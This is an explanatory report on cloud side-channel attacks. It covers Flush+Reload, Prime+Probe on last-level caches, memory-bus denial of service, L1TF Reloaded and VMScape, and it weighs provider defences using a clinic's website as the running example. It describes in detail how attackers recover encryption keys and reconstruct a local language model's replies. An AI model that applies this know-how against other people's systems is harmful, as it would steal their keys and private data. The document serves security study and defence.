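Once the stranger's virtual machine is on the clinic's server, the stranger can find out when the clinic's programs use any memory page the two tenants share, sometimes to within a microsecond. The stranger may be able to work out an encryption key from that timing, even though the page itself may hold nothing secret. The stranger cannot change the clinic's data through a shared page.

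### How tenants come to share pages

To save memory, an operating system's kernel normally loads one copy of a library (a file of ready-made code, such as encryption routines) and maps it into every program that uses it. Containers can share files in the same way. A container starts from an image, a package of files built in layers, and many customers build on the same public base layers. If the host stores such a layer only once, containers belonging to different customers may run the same library from the same physical pages.

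Virtual machines load their own files, so a hypervisor has to find duplicates by searching memory for pages with identical contents. It then keeps one copy and frees the rest. *Side Channels in the Cloud* (Bazm, Lacoste and colleagues, 2017) lists this merging, also called deduplication, among the features that weaken isolation between virtual machines. An attacker can cause a merge by loading a copy of a public program that the victim also runs.

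If a tenant writes to a shared page, the system first gives that tenant a private copy. Making the copy takes time, and the tenant can infer from the delay that another virtual machine holds an identical page. Yarom and Falkner (2014), in *FLUSH+RELOAD*, cite earlier work that used the delay to identify neighbours' operating systems and applications. Merging is too slow for an attacker to follow a program from moment to moment this way, but Flush+Reload is fast enough to do so.

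### How Flush+Reload works

The attacker chooses a cache line that is on a shared page and holds code the victim runs only during the operation the attacker wants to detect. The attacker removes the line from the processor's caches, waits briefly, then times a read of the line. If the read is fast, someone, probably the victim, used the line during the wait. If it is slow, the line came from main memory, so probably nobody used it.

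This can expose a key used in RSA, a common encryption method. Decrypting a message involves raising a number to a secret power, and one common procedure goes through the binary digits of that power in order. The program squares a number for every digit and also multiplies if the digit is 1. Suppose the attacker monitors one line of the squaring code and one line of the multiplying code. The times below are in processor clock cycles and are invented for illustration. In this example, each operation takes exactly one round.

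| Round | Squaring line | Multiplying line | What the attacker concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 280 | The victim squared. |
| 2 | 285 | 75 | The victim multiplied, so the first digit is 1. |
| 3 | 72 | 275 | The victim squared. |
| 4 | 68 | 280 | The victim squared again without multiplying, so the second digit is 0. |
| 5 | 280 | 71 | The victim multiplied, so the third digit is 1. |

Real measurements of cached and uncached reads are almost as easy to tell apart. On an Intel desktop processor, Yarom and Falkner found that virtually all reads from the nearest cache took 44 cycles. Over 98% of reads from main memory took 270 to 290 cycles, and none took less than 200. A line that the victim has just used is in the last-level cache, and reading it takes 22 to 39 cycles longer than reading from the nearest cache. The researchers counted any read under 120 cycles as evidence that the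 victim had used the line.

The attack also identifies a single cache line rather than a whole set, so unrelated activity causes fewer false positives than with Prime+Probe. The attacker doesn't need to share a core with the victim. On the Intel processors that Yarom and Falkner tested, the flush instruction cleared the line from the shared cache and every core's private caches. The victim's next use brought the line back into the shared cache, where the attacker could detect it.

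Some errors remain. An attacker who reloads the line at the moment the victim reads it will miss that use. Waiting longer between checks makes this rarer, but several uses may then look like one. The processor also loads some lines in advance in case the program needs them, and the attacker may mistake these loads for uses. On a busy container host, many other programs may use the same library, so an attacker does better to monitor code that few of them run.

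### Encryption keys in the laboratory

Yarom and Falkner tested the attack on GnuPG, a program for encrypting and signing messages, with a 2,048-bit RSA key. They recovered an average of 98.7% of the secret bits from a single signature or decryption when attacker and victim ran under one operating system, and 96.7% when the two ran in separate virtual machines. The lowest recovery rates were 95% and 90%, respectively.

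The missing bits made the positions of later bits uncertain, because a gap in the recording could be either one 1 or two 0s. But the gaps fell in different places each time. When the researchers combined random pairs of recordings from separate virtual machines, at most one bit was wrong, and they concluded that two signatures were enough to recover the key.

Yarom and Falkner tested the attack under favourable conditions. The machines were otherwise idle, and on a server with two processors the researchers made sure both programs ran on the same one. Several copies of GnuPG running at once would have blurred the signal. GnuPG's developers responded by making the program multiply for every digit and discard the results it didn't need, although Yarom and Falkner expected other side channels to still work against the new version.

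*Wait a minute! A fast, Cross-VM attack on AES* (Irazoqui, Inci and colleagues, 2014) describes a version of Flush+Reload that recovered keys for AES, another common encryption method, from a neighbouring VMware virtual machine in seconds to minutes.

### Shopping carts and passwords on commercial platforms

In *Cross-Tenant Side-Channel Attacks in PaaS Clouds*, Zhang, Juels and colleagues (2014) studied Flush+Reload outside the laboratory, on platforms that run customers' web applications in containers under a shared operating system. Getting into the same operating system as a chosen victim took at most ten attempts on DotCloud and between 5 and 120 on OpenShift, where the attempts were free. The researchers then carried out three attacks on DotCloud against victim applications they had set up themselves.

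The first attack revealed how many different items a shopper had in a cart. The attacker lured the shopper to a web page that made the shopper's browser request the cart from the victim's shop, which ran the popular Magento software. Meanwhile, the attacker's container counted calls to a function that the shop ran once for each item displayed. With zero to six items in the cart, the count was right in 65 of 70 trials. Making every reply take equally long would not have protected the shop, because the attacker did not time the replies.

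In the second attack, the researchers took over a user's account by predicting a password-reset link. Magento built these links from pseudorandom numbers, which a program calculates from a starting value. That value depended on the time and on the number the operating system had given the process. The attacker could detect when the victim read the clock and check the same clock at almost the same moment. This left about a million possible starting values, which the attacker could test against a reset link for their own account. A link for another user then had at most four possible values. Zhang and colleagues give no success rate for repeated trials.

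The third attack was on single sign-on, in which one website confirms a user's identity to another by sending an encrypted message. A method known since 1998 lets an attacker decrypt such a message by sending the recipient many altered versions and learning which ones have correct padding, the filler around the content. The developers of the victim's software, SimpleSAMLphp, had blocked this by returning the same error, with the same timing, whether or not the padding was correct. But the attacker could still detect whether the shared encryption library ran its error-reporting code. In tests with 10,000 messages of each kind, this identified 88% of those with bad padding and never flagged one with correct padding.

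Zhang and colleagues cite other researchers' estimate that decrypting a message this way could take about 335,000 altered versions. At the measured speed of roughly half a second per request, sending each version once would take about two days. An alert website operator would have time to notice the traffic, but the attack on the cache would be much harder to spot. In a local test, a bystander's web server took an average of 0.307 milliseconds to reply during Flush+Reload monitoring, compared with 0.306 without it.

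### Why providers stopped merging pages

A cloud provider can stop Flush+Reload between tenants by never letting them share a page. Other defences are easier to work around. Yarom and Falkner proposed restricting the flush instruction, but this requires new hardware, and an attacker may still be able to push the line out of the cache by loading other data. Making the clock less precise doesn't stop an attacker who uses a counter running on another core as a clock.

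VMware, which makes a widely used hypervisor, stopped merging pages between virtual machines by default in updates from late 2014. Its *Security considerations and disallowing inter-Virtual Machine Transparent Page Sharing* called the published attacks impractical in real deployments and described the change as a precaution. It also warned that the change could slow down hosts that allocate more memory to virtual machines than they physically have. Administrators can turn merging back on and can limit it to groups of virtual machines that trust each other. VMware's Instant Clone feature still creates virtual machines that share pages with the original.

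*Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) calls reuse-based attacks on processor caches "inapplicable" in public clouds because providers have disabled page merging across security boundaries. The paper's own attack therefore uses Prime+Probe.

That conclusion is sound for virtual machines on EC2, where AWS rules out shared pages. It is less certain for containers. The attacks on DotCloud did not need page merging because the containers used the same library files under one kernel. Zhang and colleagues believed that DotCloud ran on EC2. If so, attacker and victim were inside the same EC2 virtual machine, and a ban on sharing pages between virtual machines could not have protected the victim.

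### Where pages are still shared

A platform that runs different customers' containers on one kernel can give each customer separate copies of files, but this takes more memory, so fewer customers fit on a machine. Zhou, Reiter and Zhang built CacheBar, an alternative that needs less memory, into the Linux kernel. It lets containers share pages in memory but manages those pages so that customers don't share the corresponding cache lines. A customer who can't find out which approach a platform uses can ask for a separate virtual machine, which also protects against flaws in a shared kernel.

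Pages are also shared within a single tenant's virtual machine, where VMware still merges them and the operating system still loads one copy of each library. A malicious booking plug-in installed by the clinic may be able to monitor the website's encryption library, even without permission to read the key. Yarom and Falkner got their best results with the attacker and victim on the same system, as they are here. The provider cannot prevent this attack by separating customers, so the clinic has to rely on encryption software whose memory use doesn't depend on the key, or run the plug-in in another virtual machine.

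### Recovering text from a local language model

People who run a language model on their own computer avoid sending their prompts to a provider, but the model runs beside all their other software. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary program on the same computer can reconstruct some of the model's replies.

A language model produces tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words. Software on the main processor looks up each number in a table to turn it into text, even if the model runs on a GPU. The token determines which part of the table the software reads. The table is private to the model's process, so the attacker cannot use Flush+Reload on it. But the lookup code is in a library, which the operating system shares between programs by default.

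The attack needs shared pages only to learn when a lookup is about to happen. The attacker detects this by using Flush+Reload on the library code, then uses Prime+Probe on the core's level 1 cache to find roughly which part of the table the software read. In a test with 1.2 million simulated lookups, Flush+Reload detected 97.66% of them with no false alarms.

The second step gives much weaker information. The cache has 64 sets, while the two models tested had vocabularies of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, so hundreds or thousands of tokens share each set. A program trained to identify the token from a single measurement was right less than 1% of the time. Weiss and colleagues instead sorted the measurements into 64 groups and trained another language model to translate sequences of groups into text. This works because few of the possible word sequences make sense.

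The attacker first has to send prompts to the victim's model to learn which measurements go with which tokens. About 250 specially written prompts were enough, and took six minutes. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model used as a judge, rated the reconstruction as equivalent to the original. Ranges cover different combinations of computer, software library and target model.

| Material | Judged equivalent |
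|---|---|
| General chat, full replies | 57–87% |
| Medical questions, full replies | 60–93% |
| Computer code, full replies | 49–96% |
| General chat, first 32 tokens | 26–62% |
| The same, on a newer Intel processor | 32–38% |
| First 32 tokens from a live OpenClaw agent | 30% |

The judge was lenient, counting as a success one reconstruction that turned a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into one about cyanobacteria and fungi. On a stricter measure, at most 58% of full chat replies were very close in meaning to the original. For most tests, the researchers also matched cache measurements to existing texts rather than recording a model as it answered. The test on OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents locally, was fully live and is the best guide to real use. Its result was 30%, compared with 62% in the matching controlled test.

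Earlier attacks relied more on shared memory. Weiss and colleagues describe two that used Flush+Reload on the model's own data. Each token has its own entry in that data, so the attacker could identify tokens much more directly. Both attacks need the model's data to be in shared pages, which is less common than sharing a library, and one fails if the whole model fits in the GPU's memory.

The new attack would not work between EC2 customers, because they don't share memory pages or use the same core at the same time. On a personal computer, turning off SMT blocks the attack by keeping the attacker off the model's core, but Weiss and colleagues cite a performance loss of 25 to 35%. Restarting the model server makes the attacker's training data useless, but six minutes of new prompts can replace it. Giving the server a private copy of the library would remove the timing signal, but the table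 lookups would still leave traces in the cache for an attacker who found another way to time them.

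## What can an attacker learn from a shared processor without shared memory?

Banning shared memory pages stops Flush+Reload but not Prime+Probe, because tenants on many servers still compete for space in the same last-level cache. Within seconds, a tenant using Prime+Probe can learn most of a secret number from another tenant's badly written encryption code.

### How Prime+Probe works

The attacker monitors one cache set, which might have 11 slots. They first fill it with 11 lines of their own (the "prime" step) and let the victim run for a moment. They then read the 11 lines again and time the reads (the "probe" step). If every read is fast, probably nobody else used the set. If the victim loaded a line into the set, it displaced one of the attacker's lines, which now takes longer to read.

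Unlike Flush+Reload, Prime+Probe doesn't need an instruction for clearing the cache. JavaScript running in a web browser has no such instruction (TU Graz lecture, 2025).

Early versions of Prime+Probe targeted the level 1 cache, so the attacker had to run on the victim's core. Cloud providers now generally avoid running different customers on the same core at the same time, but all the cores still share the last-level cache. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical* (Liu, Yarom and colleagues, 2015) showed that an attacker could use Prime+Probe on this shared cache from another core and another virtual machine, and demonstrated the attack on several versions of GnuPG.

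### Searching 57,344 cache sets

The attacker doesn't know in advance which cache set the victim's key-dependent code will use. The processor chooses the set from the cache line's physical address, and an ordinary program knows only the lowest 12 bits of that address, which give the position within a 4-kilobyte page.

Zhao and colleagues, who had already worked out how to reach a victim's machine on Google Cloud Run, found that most machines there had Intel Skylake-SP processors or their close successors. The last-level cache of such a processor commonly has 28 slices with 2,048 sets each. Bits 6 to 16 of the address, counting from zero, select the set within a slice, and the attacker doesn't know bits 12 to 16. A complicated function of nearly the whole address selects the slice. So an attacker who knows the victim's line's position within its page still has to consider 2⁵ × 28 = 896 sets.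 A page holds 64 lines, so an attacker who doesn't know the position has to consider 896 × 64 = 57,344 sets, which is every set in the cache.

For each of these cache sets, the attacker needs an eviction set, a group of their own addresses that together fill that cache set. To find one, they load a line, read many other addresses, check whether this evicted the line, and gradually discard the addresses that made no difference. Other tenants can spoil a test by evicting the line themselves. On Cloud Run, background programs accessed a typical cache set 11.5 times per millisecond, compared with 0.29 times on a quiet lab machine.

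This noise made the existing methods nearly unusable. The best of them built an eviction set in 21 milliseconds on average in the laboratory and succeeded 98.8% of the time. On Cloud Run, it took 512 milliseconds and succeeded 56% of the time. Building all 57,344 eviction sets for the whole cache would therefore have taken about 14.6 hours (57,344 × 0.512 ÷ 0.56 seconds), but Cloud Run cuts off a request after an hour at most. The results were almost the same between 3 and 5 a.m., so waiting for a quiet time of day would help little.

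Zhao and colleagues reduced the 14.6 hours to 2.4 minutes, mainly by testing far fewer addresses. The level 2 cache selects its sets using some of the same address bits as the last-level cache, so two addresses in different level 2 sets can't share a last-level set. Sorting the addresses by level 2 set first raised the expected share of useful ones from one in 896 to one in 56. The researchers then repeatedly halved the list to find the useful addresses. In the median run, this produced eviction sets for 99.1% of the cache.

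### Recovering signature secrets on Cloud Run

The researchers tested the full attack on their own web service, which signed messages with ECDSA, a common digital signature algorithm. They deliberately used vulnerable code from OpenSSL 1.0.1e, an obsolete version of a widely used encryption library. The attacker's container was already running on the victim's machine and could send the service requests that made it sign messages. The attacker also knew the library's layout, which is public.

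ECDSA uses a new secret number, called a nonce, for each signature. The nonce here had 571 binary digits, and the vulnerable code loops through them. It does the same amount of work for a 0 as for a 1, so an attacker can't learn the digits from the total time, but the instructions for the two cases are in different cache lines. In the test program, the victim used the monitored line at the start of every round of the loop and, if the digit was 0, again in the middle. A round took about 9,700 clock cycles, so the attacker could read each digit by checking for a second use about 4,850 cycles after the first.

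The attacker identified the target set by looking for one used every 4,850 cycles, or about 410,000 times per second on a processor running at 2 billion cycles per second. In one example, the attacker recorded 50 uses of the target set and 48 of another set in the same length of time, so counting uses would not have distinguished them. But only the target's recording had a peak at the expected frequency.

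The attacker also had to refill the set before the victim used it again. Two earlier techniques averaged 2,777 and 6,024 cycles. Zhao and colleagues cut this to 1,121 by overlapping the reads of the lines instead of doing them one after another.

The table shows how much it helps the attacker to know the target's position within its page.

| | Position known | Position unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sets to prepare | 896 | 57,344 |
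| Estimated preparation time with the best earlier method | 13.7 minutes | 14.6 hours |
| Average preparation time with the new method | 2.9 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| Searches that found the target | 94.1% | 73.9% |
| Average time for a successful search | 6.1 seconds | 179.7 seconds |

For these searches, the researchers put attacker and victim in the same container to check the answers. They then ran the complete attack on 52 pairs of separate containers, with the position known. They found a signal in 47 pairs and recorded ten signatures from each. From these recordings, they extracted a median of 81% and an average of 68% of the nonce's digits, and about 3% of the extracted digits were wrong. The attack took 19 seconds on average, not counting the time to get onto the victim's machine.

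### What the digits are worth

A nonce is useless for signing anything else, but an attacker can use it to calculate the private key, which stays the same from one signature to the next. An ECDSA signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, that satisfy

s × k = h + r × d (mod n)

Here k is the nonce, d is the private key, h is a number calculated from the message, and n is a public constant. "Mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts. The attacker can know every value in this equation except k and d. An attacker who learns one complete nonce can therefore calculate the key as d = (s × k − h) ÷ r (mod n).

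With 81% of a nonce, the attacker has about 463 of its 571 binary digits, and about 14 of those are probably wrong. Guessing the other 108 would take up to 2¹⁰⁸ attempts, which is far too many. But every signature depends on the same private key, so the attacker can combine partial nonces from several signatures, using published methods that Zhao and colleagues cite. Their experiment demonstrates the theft of nonce digits, but they did not report recovering a private key.

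An attacker with the clinic's private key could sign as the clinic until it replaced the key. For example, they could pass off their own server as the clinic's website to any patient whose traffic they could redirect. The clinic can close this particular leak by keeping its encryption library up to date.

### Amazon's position and the researchers' answer

İnci and colleagues had already used Prime+Probe to extract RSA keys on EC2 in 2015, but according to Zhao and colleagues, those methods no longer work in modern clouds. The methods relied on huge pages, which are much larger than 4 kilobytes and so reveal more of the physical address. A 2-megabyte page reveals 21 digits, enough to identify the set within a slice. Programs on Cloud Run can't get huge pages. The 2015 attack also ran for a long time, while a serverless container may last only minutes.

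The attack also depended on an inclusive last-level cache, which holds a copy of every line in the cores' private caches. When an attacker evicts a line from an inclusive cache, the processor also removes it from the victim's core, so the attacker can detect the victim's next use of it. Intel abandoned this design for its servers with Skylake-SP.

In the 2022 edition of its paper on Nitro, the system that underlies EC2, AWS said that Prime+Probe on the last-level cache was not a side channel in practice, although two cooperating programs could use it to communicate very slowly. It argued that only rarely used data shows up in that cache and that an attacker needs very many samples to overcome the noise. AWS also stated that every attack of this kind to date had relied on shared cores, shared level 1 or 2 caches or similar low-level features. That was wrong, because İnci and colleagues had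 used the last-level cache in an attack on Amazon's own cloud seven years earlier.

Zhao and colleagues set out to refute this position, and their results are evidence against both reasons for it. Skylake-SP processors have a directory, the snoop filter, that tracks lines held only in private caches. Its sets are arranged in the same way as those of the last-level cache, and when an entry leaves the snoop filter, the processor also removes the line from the private cache. Monitoring the snoop filter therefore let the researchers observe code that the victim was using constantly. They needed only ten signatures per victim, on machines full of other tenants' activity. As for speed, The Register had reported in 2017 on a cache covert channel between EC2 virtual machines that carried more than 45 kilobytes per second.

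The current edition, AWS (2024), no longer contains the passage. AWS now says that "most" processor side-channel attacks have relied on sharing cores and have targeted level 1 caches, but it still concludes that EC2 provides "very strong mitigations against the possibility of practical side-channel attacks". A follow-up article, *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), describes cloud vendors as still sceptical that attackers can reach a victim's machine and overcome the noise.

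The Cloud Run experiment shows that noise alone doesn't make these attacks impractical. It is weaker evidence about EC2, where the researchers did not try the attack. They believe other clouds may be vulnerable because their techniques apply to any modern Intel server with a non-inclusive last-level cache. An attacker would also have more time on EC2 than on Cloud Run, since a virtual machine can run as long as its owner pays for it. However, a victim with a large enough virtual machine has the last-level cache to itself, and the experiment used code that careful customers should no longer be running.

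### Why no single defence covers every victim

Constant-time code runs the same instructions and uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. For example, instead of branching on a secret, a program can calculate both results and select one arithmetically. A neighbour using Flush+Reload or Prime+Probe then sees the same pattern of cache use for every key. Despite the name, a constant total time is not enough, as the vulnerable OpenSSL code showed.

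Programmers have to write such code deliberately, and it is usually slower, so they use it mainly for cryptography. AWS, for instance, has mathematically proved that secrets have a negligible effect on the timing of its encryption library, s2n-tls. The rest of a typical application lacks this protection. When the clinic's website looks up a patient, which memory the database reads depends on the patient, and rewriting the whole database to avoid this would make it extremely slow.

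AI software can leak in the same way. *ZKCache* (2026) describes a Prime+Probe attack on programs that produce zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning. Such a proof lets a company show that it ran a model correctly without revealing the model. The paper uses Prime+Probe because the attacker doesn't need to share any of the victim's files. It also cites earlier cache attacks that revealed a neural network's structure through how its matrix calculations used the cache. Constant-time encryption on the same server would not have prevented either kind of attack.

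A provider can protect all of a tenant's programs at once by partitioning the cache, giving each tenant a part that no one else can use. Neighbours then can't push out each other's data. But a tenant with a small part has to fetch more from main memory, and the parts can run out. If the provider divides an 11-slot set by slots, it can serve at most 11 tenants, although a 28-core processor could have 28 tenants with one core each. Zhao and colleagues say that partitioning often requires complex hardware and slows programs down considerably. The partitions must also cover the snoop filter, or an attacker could keep monitoring victims there. Tenants would still compete for the connections between the cores, the cache and main memory.

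EC2 customers can get a similar result by renting a larger virtual machine. AWS says that on a typical Intel server with two processors, a virtual machine half the largest available size doesn't share its last-level cache with other customers' machines. The clinic's small website would leave most of that capacity unused.

Noise from other tenants provides some protection without added overhead, but no one can rely on it. On Cloud Run, one of the two leading methods for building eviction sets succeeded less than 7% of the time, but newer methods overcame the noise almost completely. A provider could add more noise, but this would slow down every tenant, and an attacker could often compensate by recording more signatures. Noise best protects a secret that is used only once, because the attacker can't record its use again. Zhao and colleagues likewise describe randomised caches as fast but unable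 to provide comprehensive guarantees.

### Slowing a neighbour down

An attacker can also disrupt the clinic's website by competing with it for memory, which doesn't require interpreting any timing. *Memory DoS Attacks in Multi-tenant Clouds* (Zhang, Zhang and Lee, 2016) studies an attacker who has one virtual machine on the victim's server and can't send the victim any network traffic. This attacker can push the victim's data out of the cache, which forces the victim to use slower memory. They can also delay the victim's memory requests, for example by locking the memory bus, the method other researchers used to detect neighbours.

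In the laboratory, the attacker repeatedly overwrote a server's entire 15-megabyte last-level cache. A program that read about 10 megabytes of data in random order became 5.5 times slower, while one that read the same amount in sequence became 1.8 times slower. The attack had little effect on programs that used less than 5 megabytes, because their data fitted mostly into the private caches, or on those that used more than 25 megabytes, because they depended mainly on main memory anyway.

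The damage was greater on EC2, where the researchers attacked their own applications. An online shop took up to 38 times as long to respond, and its throughput fell to as little as 13% of normal. In another test, a large data-processing job ran on 20 virtual machines, and the attacker shared a server with only one of them. The job took up to 3.7 times as long, because work spread over many machines often has to wait for the slowest. These are worst-case figures from processors now about ten years old, so they may not apply to current servers.

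Constant-time code doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker isn't trying to learn anything from the victim's memory use. Cache partitioning prevents the first method but not bus locking. Firecracker limits disk and network traffic but not memory traffic. When Zhang and colleagues contacted cloud providers, the replies suggested that none of them was addressing the problem.

One defence runs on the host and needs no new hardware. It uses the processor's built-in counters to measure how a protected virtual machine normally uses memory, briefly slowing neighbouring machines to get a clean reading. If the pattern later changes sharply, the host slows the neighbours selectively to find the one responsible, then keeps that one slow. The constant monitoring reduced performance by less than 5%. However, because the counters measure a neighbour's effect and not its intent, a provider could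 throttle an innocent customer with an unusually heavy workload.

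## When can a tenant read or change memory it was never given?

Constant-time code protects the clinic's key from Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe, because those attacks reveal only which memory a program uses. Transient execution attacks can reveal what the memory contains, including a patient record that nobody has opened all day, or a key even if the clinic's encryption software is flawless. Rowhammer exploits a weakness in memory chips to change someone else's data.

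### How discarded work leaves a trace

A processor often runs instructions before determining whether they are needed. Suppose a program holds a list of 100 appointments and checks that a requested number is below 100 before reading that entry. If the check is slow, the processor predicts the outcome from earlier requests, which were all valid, and reads the entry before the check finishes. If someone then requests entry 5,000, the processor reads memory far beyond the end of the list. When the check fails, the processor discards the result, so the program never receives the value.

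A transient execution attack recovers data from instructions that the processor ran ahead of time and then discarded. The cache still holds what those instructions loaded. If one of them used a byte of a secret to choose which of 256 cache lines to load, that line is now faster to read than the other 255. An attacker who can time all 256 learns that byte.

Researchers disclosed the first such attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, in 2018. Spectre makes the processor guess wrongly which instructions to run next in the victim's own code. Developers responded by searching their programs for code that reads a secret and leaves a trace of its value, and by stopping the processor from acting on a guess there.

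### L1 Terminal Fault and its partial fixes

Memory addresses in a virtual machine normally go through two translations. The guest's tables turn a program's address into one that looks physical from inside the guest, and the hypervisor's tables turn that into a real physical address. The second translation confines the guest to its own memory.

L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), which two teams discovered in January 2018, skips that second translation on Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation. If an entry in the guest's tables is marked invalid, the processor stops translating but still checks its level 1 cache for the address in the entry, treating it as a physical address. Instructions that the processor will soon discard can use any data it finds there. A guest controls its own tables, so it can choose any physical address on the machine, but it gets the data only if they are in its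 core's level 1 cache at that moment.

Newer processors fix the flaw in hardware. On older ones, the only complete software fix is to turn off hardware support for the second translation, which *Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues) describes as too expensive for providers. Providers instead try to keep secrets out of the cache with two measures. Cache flushing empties the level 1 cache before a guest resumes. Core scheduling lets two virtual machines run on a core's two threads at the same time only if they trust each other, for example because they belong to the same customer.

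Core scheduling leaves a gap because the hypervisor may run on one thread of a core while a guest runs on the other. A strict version closes the gap by pausing the guest during that time, and turning SMT off also closes it, but both slow the machine considerably. The table shows what a malicious virtual machine could still read through L1TF, apart from its own data.

| Cache flushing | SMT on, no scheduling rule | Core scheduling | Strict core scheduling | SMT off |
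|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Host and other tenants | Host and other tenants | Host and other tenants | Host and other tenants |
| Before some returns to a guest | Host and other tenants | Host | Some host data | Some host data |
| Before every return to a guest | Host and other tenants | Host | Nothing | Nothing |

Amazon and Google both used core scheduling and flushed the cache before some returns to the guest, but skipped the flush after running kernel code that developers had reviewed. This left host data exposed, but the risk seemed small because the hypervisor normally handles little except a guest's own records while serving that guest. The Linux developers called the practical danger "debatable" in their documentation.

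### Two harmless-looking flaws combined

In 2025, researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam announced an attack called L1TF Reloaded. It combines L1TF with a "half-Spectre" flaw, which is code that can be made to read a secret ahead of time but doesn't leave a trace of its value. Such code is very common, since it needs only a list and a check on the requested position. Developers left much of it in place because it didn't appear to leak the secret.

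On a processor with L1TF, an attacker can read data from outside its own virtual machine. The attacker's virtual machine runs on both threads of one core. One thread requests a routine service from the hypervisor in a way that makes the processor briefly load data from an address the attacker chose. The other thread uses L1TF to read that data from the level 1 cache, which both threads share. Core scheduling doesn't prevent this attack and even helps it, because it ensures that the attacker's two threads run on the same core.

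The researchers tested the attack on N1 machines rented from Google and C5 machines rented from Amazon's EC2. To avoid exposing real customers, they rented dedicated hosts, so every virtual machine on them was their own. Both companies had given permission and confirmed that their dedicated and shared hosts run the same hardware and software. Otherwise the researchers worked as ordinary customers, with no inside information about the hypervisors. The victim virtual machine ran Nginx, a common web server, with default settings, and they tried to steal the private key that proves the website's identity.

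The attack read about one byte per second. The researchers assumed the Google machine had 825 gigabytes of memory, which would take more than 26,000 years to copy at that speed, so the attacker has to know where to look. The attack followed operating system records of where things are in memory, going from the host's list of running programs to the victim's virtual machine, then to the web server inside it, and finally to the key.

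About half of the bytes read at this speed on Google's machines were wrong. A single error could send the attacker to the wrong place in memory, so the program regularly checked that its findings made sense and went back if they didn't. The attacker could also check the key, because an RSA key is built from two secret prime numbers and a large number with a misread digit is very unlikely to be prime.

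On Google's cloud, 25 of 28 attempts recovered the whole key, and the other three failed in the first stage. The successful attempts took 14.2 hours on average.

| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Finding a starting point in the host's memory | 10.9 hours |
| Finding the victim's virtual machine | 2.6 hours |
| Finding the web server inside it | 0.3 hours |
| Reading the key | 0.4 hours |

The first stage depended heavily on luck and took from half an hour to three days. Noise made little difference. The researchers filled a machine with programs that constantly overwrote the cache, copied files and downloaded data, while another computer sent the victim's website 100 requests per second. All ten attempts still succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average.

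These times don't include getting onto the victim's host or working out by hand how Google's version of the kernel arranges its records. An attacker has to work out the arrangement only once, since it was the same on different hosts. The attack also makes co-location easier to confirm, because it can list the other virtual machines on the host and the programs inside them.

Unlike the cache attack on Cloud Run, L1TF Reloaded recovered a complete key from current software. The clinic could not have prevented this by updating its web server or using constant-time code.

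Neither company's monitoring detected the attacks during several months of work. Since 2018, Google had been running a system to detect certain attacks that use L1TF, which also failed to detect them. The absence of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that nobody has used such an attack.

### Why the same attack failed to reach Amazon's customers

The two clouds provide a useful comparison, because the tested machines had the same generation of processor and the same basic protections against L1TF.

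| | Google N1 | Amazon C5 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor generation | Intel Skylake | Intel Skylake |
| Main L1TF defences | Some cache flushing, core scheduling | Some cache flushing, core scheduling |
| Bytes read correctly at about one per second | About 50% | About 95% |
| Other guests' memory in the host kernel's main map | Yes | No |
| What the attack obtained | The web server's private key | Host data, including a list of virtual machines |

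The attack read memory more accurately on Amazon's machines than on Google's, where an additional defence that Google has not described caused errors. Google's defence only slowed the attacker down, while Amazon's prevented the theft of customers' data by keeping it out of the attacker's reach.

An attacker can trick the hypervisor into loading data only if the data's address is in the host kernel's map of memory. AWS removes guests' memory from that map, so the hypervisor has no address through which to load the clinic's key, even by mistake. AWS says this design made its Nitro hypervisor immune to the original L1TF attack.

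The protection does not cover all of the host's memory. *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues, 2025) describes finding and reading the host's records about a victim's virtual machine in a different part of the map. It does not establish whether any guest data remained elsewhere, such as in buffers for network and disk traffic. AWS says that separate hardware handles that traffic on Nitro machines and that the data do not pass through the host's memory, which would rule out one likely place. Host data can also show an attacker how the host's memory is arranged, which makes it easier to exploit an ordinary software bug and could let the attacker take over the host.

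AWS told customers that their data were not at risk and they did not need to do anything. Google agreed that the attack directly threatened its customers and paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud security programme had ever given.

### What the better defences cost

Both companies patched the piece of code that the researchers had used. The researchers expected no slowdown from the patch, but they did not consider such patches a lasting solution. Google had tried in 2020 to remove all the half-Spectre code it could find from KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, but had missed this piece. No tool can reliably find all such code, and programmers keep adding more.

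Removing guest memory from the hypervisor's memory map protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, and Hertogh and colleagues describe the performance overhead as low. Deciding which memory is sensitive is difficult, however, because the hypervisor sometimes needs access to a guest's data.

Google responded to the attack by turning on address space isolation for its L1TF-vulnerable machines. The hypervisor normally works with a limited memory map that leaves out sensitive data. When it needs data outside that map, it switches to the full map and applies the slow protections only then. *Address Space Isolation (ASI)*, a presentation by Weisse, Shahid and colleagues at Google, had described the existing defences as either slow or incomplete. Address space isolation still leaves some host data readable, and its safety depends on what an attacker can do while the full map is in use.

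A more thorough option is to run the hypervisor and the guests on different cores. They then never share a level 1 cache, which also protects the host's own data. Researchers have built such a system, Quarantine, but have not reported how fast it is with more than one virtual machine.

A customer's simplest option is to avoid the older processors. When Hertogh and colleagues checked the general-purpose machine types that use Intel processors, 4 of Amazon's 10 and 4 of Google's 20 could run on hardware vulnerable to L1TF. Neither company publishes how many vulnerable machines it has. The clinic can choose a newer type, but this protects it only from L1TF. Researchers have since found other flaws that leak data within a core, including some on AMD processors.

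### VMScape

VMScape, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, exploits the branch predictor, the circuit that predicts which instructions a program will run next. Its predictions are based on past behaviour, so a guest can train it to predict wrongly when the host's software runs. Processors had protections against this for the host's kernel, but those protections did not fully separate the guest from ordinary host programs such as QEMU, which may do much of a hypervisor's work.

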